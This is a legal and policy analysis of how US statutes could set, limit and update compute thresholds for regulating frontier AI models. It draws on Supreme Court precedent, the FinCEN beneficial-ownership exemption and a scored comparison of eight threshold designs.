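Soon afterward, the Court affirmed rulings that applied the same principle to agency regulations, including a case in which both chambers had acted without the president. An AI law therefore can't let the House, the Senate or the two together reject a new threshold by a vote that doesn't go to the president. A joint resolution, which the Congressional Review Act uses, is valid because it does go to the president.

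Waiting periods don't have this problem. In *Sibbach v. Wilson* (1941), an injured woman refused a medical examination that a judge had ordered under the new rules for civil lawsuits. The Supreme Court had written those rules under a law that required it to send them to Congress and wait until the end of the session. The justices upheld the rules and described the wait as a familiar way for Congress to check that a delegated power was serving its purpose.

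*Chadha* distinguished that arrangement from a veto because Congress still had to pass a law to block the rules. Its example was the rules of evidence for federal courts, which the Court sent to Congress in February 1973. Congress passed a law the next month to stop them from taking effect, and enacted its own version in 1975. The wait worked there because legislators cared about the subject and the president was willing to sign.

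*Chadha* also limits which review procedures Congress could copy from other laws. In the EU, either the Parliament or the Council can extend the three-month review of a new threshold. If an American law let the Senate alone add 90 days to a waiting period, a court would probably treat that as a temporary one-chamber veto. The Atomic Energy Act provision that lets committees shorten or waive the wait has a similar weakness, because a committee would be changing when a rule takes effect. Congress can avoid both problems by writing the length of the wait and any exceptions into the statute.

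Striking down a legislative veto can leave an agency with more power than Congress meant to give it. In *Chadha*, the Court removed the veto and left the Attorney General's power to suspend deportations in place. In *Alaska Airlines v. Brock* (1987), it removed a veto from a law protecting airline workers and kept the rest of the law. Suppose Congress lets the Commerce Department set any threshold, but only because the House can reject a bad one. If a court removes the House's veto and keeps the rest, Commerce can set any threshold without that check. Congress could prevent this by providing that the agency's power ends if a court strikes down the veto.

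### Holding the agency to the number

The Supreme Court held in *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) that an agency can't change a number in a statute without permission, even if the number produces absurd results. The Clean Air Act required permits for facilities that emitted more than 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the facility. Those thresholds made sense for pollutants such as sulfur dioxide, but ordinary buildings can emit far more carbon dioxide. The EPA estimated that applying the thresholds to greenhouse gases would increase the number of facilities needing an operating permit from under 15,000 to about 6.1 million, so it raised the threshold for those gases to as much as 100,000 tons.

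The Court held that the EPA couldn't rewrite the statutory numbers. It also rejected the reading of the law that had made the change seem necessary, so a facility's greenhouse gas emissions alone wouldn't trigger the permit requirement.

The same reasoning would apply to an AI law that set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and gave no one power to change it. If 235 models exceeded the threshold by 2030 and most were harmless, the agency still couldn't raise it to 10^27. The statute behind Form 13F seemed to let the SEC only lower the form's threshold, so the SEC would have faced this precedent if it had gone ahead with its plan to raise it.

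When Congress does give an agency power over a threshold, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) affects how judges review the agency's use of that power. For 40 years, under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. *Loper Bright* ended that, and judges now decide for themselves what the statute means. If the statute gives the agency discretion, the court determines how far that discretion extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists the end of *Chevron* deference among the obstacles to updating a regulatory definition quickly.

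If a law let an agency set the threshold anywhere from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, a court's approach would depend on the kind of dispute.

| Dispute | What the court decides | Who has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The agency sets the threshold at 5 × 10^27 | Whether the number is above the ceiling | The challenger |
| The agency counts fine-tuning, and the statute doesn't say whether it should | What the statute means, without deferring to the agency | Whoever has the better reading |
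| The agency sets 3 × 10^26, and a company wants 5 × 10^26 | Whether the agency considered the evidence and gave sensible reasons | The agency |

In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), a case about the risks of storing nuclear waste, the Supreme Court told judges to be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. Courts would probably defer similarly to an agency's forecast of which AI models will be dangerous next year. They can easily enforce a floor and a ceiling, but this deference means they will offer less protection against a biased choice of threshold between the two.

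Judges would now decide for themselves whether the FRONTIER Act's power to "increase" the threshold also lets an official reverse an increase. In *NRDC v. Abraham*, a court read the ratchet for appliances strictly, against the Energy Department's wishes.

Requirements to report to Congress are harder to enforce than numerical limits. In *NRDC v. Hodel* (1988), the federal appeals court in Washington declined to judge the quality of a report that the Interior Department owed Congress on offshore oil leases. The court thought Congress was better placed to decide whether it had received what it asked for. Individual members usually can't sue, because *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) held that a general loss of legislative power isn't a personal injury. If Congress wants a threshold to be invalid without a complete report, it should write that into the statute and authorize courts to review the report's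 contents.

Lawsuits are also slow. The phone companies' case concerned a charge for early 2022, and the Supreme Court decided it in June 2025. New charges had replaced it by then, and courts normally won't rule on a dispute that is over. The justices heard the case anyway, because each charge lasted only three months and the challengers would keep facing new ones. The same exception could apply to a compute threshold that an agency updates often, but a ruling years later would do little for a company that had already paid for its audits.

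### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress before it uses a power of great economic and political significance. The Supreme Court has relied on this doctrine to reject a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people and a plan to move the country away from coal power.

The most important recent case is the Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had imposed tariffs on nearly every country under a 1977 emergency law that lets the president "regulate" importation. Six justices held that the law doesn't authorize any tariffs. Only three of them, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett, relied on the major questions doctrine, while Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough.

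Roberts compared the emergency law with statutes that do grant power over tariffs. One caps a temporary tariff at 15 percent and 150 days. Others set a cap of 50 percent or require an investigation and public hearings. He took these limits as evidence that when Congress grants such power, it does so explicitly and with restrictions.

By that reasoning, a band makes a delegation easier to defend. A clause allowing "any number from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP" leaves little doubt that Congress meant the agency to change the threshold and considered how far it could go. A challenger would have trouble arguing that a change within those limits needed clearer permission.

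The doctrine threatens an agency more when it relies on vague wording. Suppose a statute sets the threshold at 10^26 and separately lets the Secretary issue rules "necessary to carry out this Act". A Secretary who used that general power to regulate every model above 10^22 would cover models trained with less computation than GPT-3, and would probably lose in court. *Utility Air* alone might be enough to defeat the rule.

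The word "modify" in a statute can limit how far an agency may move the threshold. In *MCI v. AT&T* (1994), the Court held that a power to modify a requirement allowed only moderate changes. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), it held that a power to "waive or modify" student loan rules didn't allow the government to cancel $430 billion of debt. Because that case involved relieving people of an obligation, its reasoning could also apply to an agency that raised a threshold high enough to exempt nearly the whole industry. A statute that lets the agency "set" the threshold within stated limits avoids a dispute over how large a modification can be.

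The case would be harder under a law like the AI Kill Switch Act, which would clearly let an agency change the threshold but sets no limits. If the agency extended the law from a dozen companies to thousands, the companies could argue that Congress had only the leading developers in mind. The agency could answer that Congress had expressly given it the power, and that AI is a matter of national security. Justice Kavanaugh, who dissented in the tariff case with Thomas and Alito, doesn't think the major questions doctrine applies to national security or foreign affairs. But requirements imposed on American companies look mostly domestic, and he accepts the doctrine in domestic cases.

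### The president's control of agencies

Congress could once protect some agencies from the White House by letting the president remove their leaders only for misconduct or neglect. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about an FTC commissioner. According to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, a law firm's summary, the Court held 6–3 that the president must be free to remove the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. The National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* contrasts the decision with another ruling that kept a Federal Reserve official in place.

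Congress therefore probably can no longer create an AI commission that could ignore the president's wishes. The FTC would have no protection from presidential pressure if the Transparency Act gave it power over a threshold. Requiring two departments to agree would also offer limited protection, because the president can remove the heads of both. Numerical limits bind an agency no matter who controls it, so they have become more valuable as protection against pressure from the White House.

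The ruling also weakens one constitutional argument for an approval requirement. In the phone companies' case, Kavanaugh worried that no elected official was responsible for what independent agencies did, and he suggested that the agencies might have to submit their rules to Congress for approval. If the president controls the agency, that concern mostly disappears, and Congress would have to justify an approval requirement on other grounds.

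### Who could sue?

A federal court will hear a case only if the person suing has "standing", which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. A company has little trouble showing this when an agency sets the threshold too low. If the agency lowers the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations and a startup has a model that used 5 × 10^25, the cost of complying is an injury, and a ruling against the agency would remove that cost.

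The startup may be able to sue even if it was founded after the agency issued the rule. In *Corner Post v. Federal Reserve* (2024), a truck stop that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 rule on debit card fees. The Court held that the usual six-year limit for suing began when the rule first injured the business. A company founded in 2030 could therefore challenge a 2027 threshold that was still in force.

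It is much harder to sue over a threshold that is too high. An exempt model may put the whole population at risk, and the harm may never happen. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court required a future injury to be "certainly impending", although it acknowledged that a substantial risk had sometimes been enough. In 2024 it unanimously rejected a challenge to the rules for an abortion drug, because the doctors who sued didn't use the drug and couldn't show that other people's use of it would injure them.

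Groups have sometimes used statistics to win the right to sue. In 2006 the appeals court in Washington let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge an exemption for a chemical that damages the ozone layer. An expert estimated the added lifetime risk of skin cancer at about 1 in 200,000, which implied that the exemption would give two to four of the group's nearly 500,000 members the disease. Nobody can make a comparable estimate for AI-assisted attacks, because there is no established rate of such attacks.

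Laws that require companies to publish information offer a better route to court. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), election regulators had decided that a lobbying group fell outside a legal definition, so it didn't have to disclose its donors and spending. The Court let voters sue because they had lost information they said the law entitled them to see. If an agency raised a compute threshold and a developer stopped publishing safety reports, researchers who used those reports could make a similar argument. The Court has since become stricter about this kind of injury, so the researchers would have to show how they used the reports. They would have no such claim if the law required only confidential testing.

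States might also be able to sue. In 2007, Massachusetts won a Supreme Court challenge to the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases. The Court let it sue partly because rising seas were taking its coastline. In 2023, however, the Court ruled that states could not sue over how the federal government enforced immigration law. If a federal AI law displaced a state's own, that state might have a stronger claim than the states in those two cases, because raising the federal threshold could leave a developer with no safety duties under state or federal law.

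The plaintiff with the clearest injury might be a large AI company. Courts have long let businesses challenge decisions that help their competitors. If a rule exempted every model below 10^27, a developer with larger models would still have to pay for audits while its smaller rivals didn't. It could sue to keep the threshold low, possibly to burden those rivals, the same motive that makes established companies a threat to fair regulation. But if the rule exempted the largest companies too, none of them would have a reason to sue.

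Congress can't remove the requirement that a plaintiff show an injury, even by giving every citizen a right to sue. But it can require companies to publish their safety reports, which would let more people show an injury when an agency raised the threshold too far.

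## How can an agency get round the limits, or fail to act?

A court can hold an agency to a floor or a ceiling, but the agency can still change which models the law covers in practice without changing the threshold. It can exempt a class of models, change how companies count their computation, or stop enforcing the law. It can also do nothing while the threshold goes out of date.

### Exempting nearly everyone

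The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 is a good test of how broadly an agency can use a power to grant exemptions. Criminals often hide money behind shell companies, which exist only on paper, and in most states people can form one without disclosing who owns it. The Act required companies to report their owners to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury Department. Congress enacted it as part of a defense bill, overriding a veto that President Trump had cast for reasons unrelated to the Act.

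Congress wrote the main numbers into the law. Anyone with at least 25 percent of a company counts as an owner, for example, and the exemption for large businesses requires more than 20 full-time employees and more than $5 million in yearly receipts. The Act listed 23 kinds of exempt company, most of which were already overseen by another regulator. It also let the Treasury Secretary exempt any other "entity or class of entities" by regulation.

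The conditions on that power look strict. The Secretary must determine that reports from these companies would neither serve the public interest nor be "highly useful" against money laundering, terrorist financing and other crimes. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security must agree in writing.

In March 2025 the Treasury used the power to exempt every company formed in the United States. According to GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026), the original rule would have applied to 32,556,929 companies, and the new one left about 20,000, all formed abroad. The Treasury made this 99.94 percent cut without having to change any of the numbers in the Act.

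The usual procedures didn't delay FinCEN's regulation, *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025), which took effect on the day of publication. The public could comment only afterward. FinCEN cited "good cause" to skip the Congressional Review Act's 60-day wait, because companies faced a reporting deadline of March 21. But the rule came out five days after that deadline, and the Treasury had announced on March 2 that it wouldn't enforce the law against American companies.

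Requiring three departments to agree was a weak check because all three heads answer to the president, whose deregulation order the rule cited as support. GAO found that the rule's explanation contained no analysis to support the claim that the reports wouldn't be highly useful. A year earlier, the Treasury's own risk assessment had called the lack of timely ownership information the most significant gap in the country's defenses against money laundering. FinCEN estimated that the change would save businesses about $9 billion a year, but it couldn't estimate the value of the intelligence it would lose.

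The Treasury also excused US citizens and other "U.S. persons" who own foreign companies, using a broader power. Congress had placed the new reporting duty inside the Bank Secrecy Act, an older law that lets the Secretary make "appropriate exemptions" from its requirements. An AI law that Congress adds to an existing statute could likewise fall under a general exemption power in that statute, even if its sponsors carefully limited the exemption power they wrote into it.

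The exemption also narrowed a New York law that requires some companies to report their owners. That law uses the federal definition of which companies must report, so it now covers only companies formed abroad. A state AI law that used a federal definition of a frontier model could be narrowed in the same way.

### What happened to the exemption

The Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026. *FinCEN eliminates beneficial ownership reporting requirements for U.S. companies and persons*, a summary by the law firm Davis Polk, cites FinCEN's latest estimate that 28,000 companies are still covered. It adds that a later administration could in theory restore the old rule.

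A new government couldn't restore the old data. FinCEN plans to delete what US persons have already reported. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, describes this as a single sweep of the database. Companies had borne about 40 percent of the expected first-year cost of reporting by the end of 2024, so a new government would have to ask them to repeat much of that work. An AI agency that exempted a class of models and deleted their safety reports would make its decision similarly hard to reverse, even under a statute that allowed reversal.

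This was not obviously capture. NFIB, a small-business lobby, campaigned to repeal the Act and destroy the data, and it reports that 87 members of Congress urged FinCEN to delete the data and finish the rule. Supporters can fairly say that the exemption was elected officials' response to an unpopular burden. But 87 members are far short of a majority, and the exemption gave opponents most of what they would have gained from repeal, without a vote in either chamber.

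On October 27, 2026, 19 months after the exemption first took effect, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, they argue that the Treasury rewrote the Act to exempt nearly everyone Congress meant to cover, and they want a federal court in Oregon to cancel the 2025 and 2026 rules and halt the deletion. The Treasury's best argument is the text, which allows an exemption for any "class" and sets no maximum size. The states can answer that Congress wouldn't have drafted 23 careful exceptions if it had meant to let the Treasury exempt almost everyone. The exemption stays in force while the case proceeds.

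Suppose an AI law lets an agency set the threshold anywhere from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, and another section lets it exempt "any class of models" whose regulation would not serve the public interest. The agency could leave the threshold at 10^26 and exempt every model from an American company, which would respect the ceiling but leave the law with little to regulate. The SEC relied on a similar exemption power in its 2020 proposal to raise the Form 13F threshold.

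### Changing what counts

An agency can get a similar result by deciding which computation counts toward the threshold. Suppose a developer builds a model in four steps:

- it starts from an older "parent" model that took 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train;
- it enlarges that model and trains it further, using 7.5 × 10^25;
- it uses 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic training data;
- it fine-tunes the result with 10^25.

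The total is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and the threshold is 10^26.

| What the agency leaves out | Computation that counts | Is the model covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 1.4 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and synthetic data | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The parent model's training | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The parent's training and fine-tuning | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| All three | 7.5 × 10^25 | No |

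Leaving out all three halves the count, which for a model built in these proportions has the same effect as doubling the threshold to 2 × 10^26. An agency that can only lower the threshold could still loosen the law this way.

A wider count can extend the law too far. Suppose a startup uses 10^23 FLOP to adapt a free model that another company trained with 1.2 × 10^26. If the original training counts toward the startup's total, the startup becomes a frontier developer, and so does everyone else who adapts that model. SB 1047's separate threshold for fine-tuned models would have avoided this. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

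Some exclusions have a legitimate reason. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute, because they found that performance improves measurably, by about 2 percent, at around that level. In the example, fine-tuning is about 8 percent of the earlier training, so it wouldn't count. But training after pre-training has grown since they wrote. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, its charts suggested that this later stage had used about as much compute as pre-training. If so, a rule that ignored the later stage would have missed about half of the model's training compute.

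Training compute is hardest to count when one model helps train another. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation and similar methods can cut the computation a developer needs by a factor of up to about ten, and they suggest taking that saving into account. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could then count as 2 × 10^26. The correction makes sense, but an agency free to choose any factor from one to ten would have as much discretion as if it could set the threshold anywhere from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

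### Declining to enforce

The Treasury's announcement on March 2, 2025, freed American companies from the reporting duty in practice before any rule changed. A required waiting period or report to Congress wouldn't have applied to the announcement, because those requirements apply only to new rules.

Courts rarely interfere with an agency's decision not to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the unapproved use of the drugs. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges normally can't review a decision not to enforce. It left room for review when a statute gives the agency guidelines for enforcement, or when an agency adopts a policy so extreme that it abandons its responsibilities. Few challengers have won on the second ground.

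Congress can reduce the problem by letting others enforce the law too, as it does by letting state attorneys general bring cases under the federal law on children's online privacy. To enforce a compute threshold, though, a state would need to know how much computation a company had used, and the company might have reported that only to the federal agency.

### Missing the deadline

Limits on changing a threshold matter only if the agency tries to change it, and agencies often don't act even when the law sets a deadline. Congress gave FinCEN one year to issue the original rule on company owners, and FinCEN took about nine months longer. Three years after the Dodd-Frank Act, regulators had missed about 60 percent of the rulemaking deadlines that had come due.

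The Corporate Transparency Act also requires the Treasury to review the Act's exemptions continuously. If it finds that exempt companies are involved in significant abuse, it has 90 days to explain this to Congress and recommend a remedy. FinCEN officials told GAO that they would finish the exemption rule before starting the review. They had planned to finish the rule in 2025 but missed that date too, partly because of a government shutdown. FinCEN must report to Congress only if it finds significant abuse, so postponing the review also postpones any report. GAO recommended that the Treasury identify ways to fill the gap in ownership information, but FinCEN disagreed.

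An agency may also fail to act partly because it lacks staff or money. Congress gave the AI Safety Institute, the predecessor of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, up to $10 million for fiscal year 2024. That is a seventh of what Heim and Koessler estimated it would cost to rent the chips for one training run of 10^26 FLOP. The FTC, which would control the threshold under the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, told Congress in May 2025 that it planned to cut its staff from about 1,300 to about 1,100. The FRONTIER Act would give control of the threshold to an official whose office hasn't been created yet.

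More experts wouldn't necessarily get an agency to act. The Energy Department, which would propose changes under S. 2938, runs national laboratories with some of the world's fastest supercomputers, but it missed all 34 of its appliance deadlines. The labs would help it judge an AI model, but the department would still have to write the rule, answer the comments and get the rule through White House review.

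A court can order an agency to act when it has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed" a decision. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited this to specific actions that a law requires. A duty to "review the threshold by January 1, 2029" would qualify, but a duty to "keep the threshold up to date" probably wouldn't. The court can require the agency to make a decision but can't tell it which number to choose.

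A court might not order an agency to act even when the agency has missed a clear deadline. In 1991 a drug company complained that the Food and Drug Administration was taking far longer than the 180 days the law allowed for its applications. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the agency was breaking the law but refused to intervene, because an order would only have moved the company ahead of others in the same queue. The federal appeals court in Denver, however, has held that judges must enforce a firm statutory deadline. An agency usually keeps its power to act after missing a deadline, so a late threshold would still be valid.

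Lawsuits can at least make an agency act sooner. In 2008, Congress gave the Transportation Department three years to require better rear visibility in new cars. The statute let the department postpone the rule if it told Congress, and the department did so repeatedly. Safety groups sued in September 2013, and the department issued the rule in March 2014, three years late.

### Putting exemptions and counting under the same limits

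The simplest protection against a broad exemption is to apply the limits on the threshold to exemptions as well. A clause might read: "The Secretary may not exempt a model that the Secretary could not exclude by changing the threshold." With a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, the agency could not exempt a model above 10^27. It could still exempt every model below that, but it could also have excluded those models openly by raising the threshold.

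If the agency may only lower the threshold from 10^26, the clause would bar every exemption above that number, even one for a startup's plainly harmless customer service model. Congress could instead allow exemptions for individual models that pass a safety test, and have each one expire after a year. That would be manageable for 20 models but slow for 200. Capping exemptions at, say, a tenth of the models above the threshold would prevent another 99.94 percent exemption, but an agency could use up the cap on favored companies unless the test was strict.

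Congress could require the agency to recalculate the compute of known models whenever it changed how compute is counted. A change that removed a covered model would have to satisfy the same limits and waiting period as an increase in the threshold, and one that brought in new models would have to satisfy the rules for a decrease. But a statute that lists what to count will miss development methods nobody has invented yet, and one that says "all computation that contributes to the model" leaves the agency to decide what contributes.

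### Making the agency decide

A compulsory review should have a fixed date and consider both raising and lowering the threshold. The agency would have to publish its decision, the data behind it and its reasons, even if it kept the old number. Duties to make recommendations, like those in S. 5616 and SB 53, produce advice, but an agency with power over the number should have to issue a final decision, because a court can review a final decision.

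A reluctant agency can meet a review requirement by writing a short report and changing nothing. It can also miss the deadline. The Clean Air Act has required the EPA to review its national air quality standards every five years since 1980, and the EPA has often finished late, sometimes on a schedule set by a court. The reviews still matter, because outsiders can sue when the agency misses a deadline and can challenge the reasons it gives for its decision.

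Congress can add pressure by writing into the law a change that takes effect automatically if the agency misses its deadline. In 1984 it told the EPA to set standards for treating hazardous waste before burial. If the EPA missed the final deadline, in May 1990, the law would ban burial of any waste that still lacked a standard. This gave companies that might otherwise have welcomed a delay a strong reason to want the standards finished. The EPA met that deadline for the last group of wastes.

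For a law aimed at a fixed danger, the clause might read, "If the Secretary publishes no decision within two years, the threshold falls to a quarter of its current level." Suppose the right threshold falls by a factor of three each year and the agency never acts. After four years, a fixed threshold would be 81 times too high. With two automatic cuts, it would be about five times too high.

But an agency that likes the automatic change can get it by missing the deadline, without giving reasons that anyone could challenge. The change should therefore move the threshold in the opposite direction from the pressure that legislators fear most. That is easy when they fear pressure to raise the threshold and it ought to fall. But if the law aims at the largest training runs and companies want a higher threshold, an automatic increase would reward them for slowing the agency down. A small automatic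 increase, well below the growth of training runs, would limit that reward and still bring the threshold partly up to date.

### Tying the threshold to a measurement

Indexing removes the need for a decision by tying the threshold to a measured quantity. Companies planning a large merger have to notify the government in advance, and in 2000 Congress set the main threshold for this at $50 million. Since 2005 the FTC has adjusted it every year for growth in the economy, and it reached $126.4 million in 2025. The FTC only calculates the new figure, and the companies have little influence over the size of the US economy.

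AI has no equally good measure. The size of the largest training run is the obvious choice for a law aimed at the leading models, but a single company could manipulate it. Using several companies' runs would make that harder. Suppose ten developers report their largest runs, the highest claim is 10^28 FLOP, and the median is 10^27. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would be 10^27 FLOP, while one set at a tenth of the median would be 10^26. If the company with the highest claim doubled it, the median-based threshold would not change.

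Any such formula needs reliable reports, so the law would have to require developers to disclose their training compute and let an auditor check it. A federal body should publish the official figure, since a law that automatically adopted a private group's estimates would invite a constitutional challenge. Capping each year's change, for example at a factor of five, would limit the damage from a false report or a mistake.

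Indexing is much harder for a law aimed at a fixed danger. The threshold would have to follow improvements in algorithms, and estimates of those improvements are so uncertain that an index based on them could put the threshold almost anywhere. The agency could instead test smaller models each year to see which had become dangerous, but someone would have to choose the tests and define failure, and companies could lobby over both.

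## Which combination holds up best against both capture and obsolescence?

A ceiling limits how far an agency that wants to help industry can raise the threshold, but it can't make an idle agency act. Requiring approval for changes stops bad ones but can also stop good ones. One way to compare the limits is to imagine eight versions of the same law, each starting with a compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and consider how each would handle the same six kinds of problems over three years.

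### Eight designs and six cases

| Design | How the threshold can change |
|---|---|
| Fixed | Only by a new statute |
| Fully delegated | The agency may set any number |
| Band | The agency may set any number from 10^25 to 10^27 |
| Raise-only | The agency may set any number at or above 10^26 |
| Lower-only | The agency may set any number at or below 10^26 |
| Notify-and-wait | The agency may set any number, effective 60 days after a report to Congress |
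| Approval | The agency may propose any number, effective if Congress enacts a joint resolution |
| Mixed | The agency may set any number from 10^25 to 10^27, under the conditions below |

Under the mixed design, the agency can lower the threshold immediately and take public comments afterward. To raise it, the agency must go through ordinary rulemaking, report to Congress and wait 60 days. It must also publish a decision every year. If it misses the deadline, the threshold automatically falls to a third of its level, though never below 10^25. After two years, the agency loses its power over the threshold unless Congress renews it. Any increase above 10^26 then lapses, but any decrease remains in effect.

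The six cases are:

- **Better algorithms:** The law aims at a fixed danger, and the computation needed to produce it falls threefold a year. The right threshold drops to 3.7 × 10^24.
- **Larger training runs:** The law aims at the leading models, and the largest runs grow fivefold a year. The right threshold rises to 1.3 × 10^28.
- **An agency that favors industry:** The right threshold stays at 10^26, but the agency wants 10^28.
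- **An agency that seeks reach:** The right threshold stays at 10^26, but the agency wants 10^24.
- **A deadlocked Congress:** Algorithms improve as in the first case, and Congress passes nothing.
- **An inactive agency:** Algorithms improve as in the first case, and the agency never changes the threshold.

The results also depend on assumptions about timing and about how Congress acts. An ordinary rule takes a year, and the agency picks the number that was right when it began the rulemaking. An immediate decrease still takes three months, because the agency has to test models and write the rule. Except in the deadlock case, Congress approves a sound rule six months after receiving it, refuses a bad one, and renews the mixed design's band unchanged. Congress never writes a new number itself, and it never blocks a change under notify-and-wait, just as it blocked none of the increases in the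 export threshold for computers.

### Where each threshold ends up

The table shows the error at the end of the third year, in orders of magnitude. A plus sign means the threshold is too high and misses models the law should cover, and a minus sign means it is too low and covers too many. An error of 1.0 is a factor of ten, and 0.5 is a factor of about three.

| Design | Better algorithms | Larger runs | Favors industry | Seeks reach | Deadlock | Inactive agency |
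|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | +1.4 | −2.1 | 0 | 0 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Fully delegated | +0.5 | −0.7 | +2.0 | −2.0 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Band | +0.5 | −1.1 | +1.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Raise-only | +1.4 | −0.7 | +2.0 | 0 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| Lower-only | +0.5 | −2.1 | 0 | −2.0 | +0.5 | +1.4 |
| Notify-and-wait | +0.6 | −0.8 | +2.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +1.4 |
| Approval | +0.7 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
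| Mixed | +0.4 | −1.1 | +1.0 | −1.0 | +0.6 | +0.5 |

The mixed design is best in only two columns, but its largest error, 1.1, is smaller than any other design's because of the automatic cut. Without the cut, an inactive agency would leave the threshold at 10^26, as it does under the other seven designs.

The approval requirement works very well as long as Congress is careful and willing to vote. But if the companies that captured the agency had also won over Congress, Congress would approve the increase to 10^28. Deadlock is also a realistic worry. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, finds interest in AI safety laws in both parties but says divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain.

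The errors for larger training runs may matter less in practice than they appear to. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) projected that the total computation AI developers use will grow about fourfold a year at the median, and assumed that developers will divide it among large and small models much as they did from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 81 models above 10^26 FLOP, 27 above 10^27 and 3 above 10^28. A band that stops at 10^27 would therefore leave the agency with 27 models to oversee, which is probably manageable. But the uncertainty is large. Their 90 percent range for 10^27 is 9 to 56 models, and they expect the medians to be somewhat low because their data include only notable models.

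A threshold that moved with the largest training run would handle this case better than any of the eight designs. Kumar and Manning expect the number of new models within one order of magnitude of the largest run to stay at about 14 to 16 a year through 2028. But such a threshold would move in the wrong direction for a law aimed at a fixed danger.

The first two cases may also happen together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that much of the measured progress in algorithms comes from using them at larger scale, where some methods work better, rather than from a steady supply of new ideas. If so, faster growth in training runs would also speed up efficiency gains, and a slowdown in one would slow the other.

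### Reports, audits and bars on deployment

How much an error matters depends on what the threshold triggers. An unnecessary report costs a company little, but a missing one may leave the government unaware of a dangerous model. Suppose, then, that a reporting threshold set too high does 10 times as much harm as one set too low by the same amount. For an outside audit, which costs more, suppose the ratio is 4, as in the earlier examples. For a ban on deployment, suppose the two errors are equally harmful, because covering a harmless model can keep it off the market.

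Each score in the next table is the sum of a design's six errors, after multiplying the plus errors by 10, 4 or 1. For an audit, the mixed design's plus errors add up to 2.5 and its minus errors to 2.1, so its score is 4 × 2.5 + 2.1 = 12.1. Lower scores are better, and scores can be compared only within a column.

| Design | Report | Audit | Bar on deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 45 | 19.3 | 6.4 |
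| Fully delegated | 47 | 20.2 | 7.1 |
| Band | 36 | 15.6 | 5.5 |
| Raise-only | 64 | 25.9 | 7.0 |
| Lower-only | 28 | 13.6 | 6.5 |
| Notify-and-wait | 48 | 21.0 | 7.4 |
| Approval | 37 | 15.4 | 4.6 |
| Mixed | 27 | 12.1 | 4.6 |

Lower-only authority is nearly as good as the mixed design if the threshold triggers a report, but it drops to fifth place if the threshold triggers a bar on deployment. The approval requirement rises from fourth place to a tie for first. If wrongly covering a harmless model were twice as bad as missing a dangerous one, approval would clearly win, scoring 5.7 against 6.7 for the mixed design (lower is better). This supports the choice in S. 2938 to combine a bar on deployment with an approval requirement.

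*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper that proposes compute thresholds for pausing AI development, argues instead that regulators should be able to revise thresholds quickly because better algorithms would soon make any fixed number outdated. That makes sense for someone who thinks one missed model could be catastrophic, since the ratio would then be far above 1 even for a bar.

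A law can also use more than one threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* describes a 2024 model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, that has two. Developers of smaller models would register and run standard tests, while developers of larger ones would need a permit before training or deployment. Congress could put the registration threshold under the mixed design and require its own approval for any change to the permit threshold. An agency that suspected a smaller model was dangerous could then demand information about it immediately, but couldn't take it off the market without a vote in Congress.

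State laws also affect these weights. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties of the kinds it covers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan released a summary in November, but not yet the full text, of a revised version that would preserve state laws that are more protective. Under that version, if a federal agency mistakenly raised its threshold to 10^27 FLOP, California's SB 53 could still apply to a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would reduce the harm.

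### What could change the ranking

The scores favor designs that can lower the threshold, because three of the six cases involve better algorithms. A legislature that worried mainly about larger training runs would rank the designs differently. It would also need a different automatic change in the mixed design, because a cut would further lower a threshold that was already too low.

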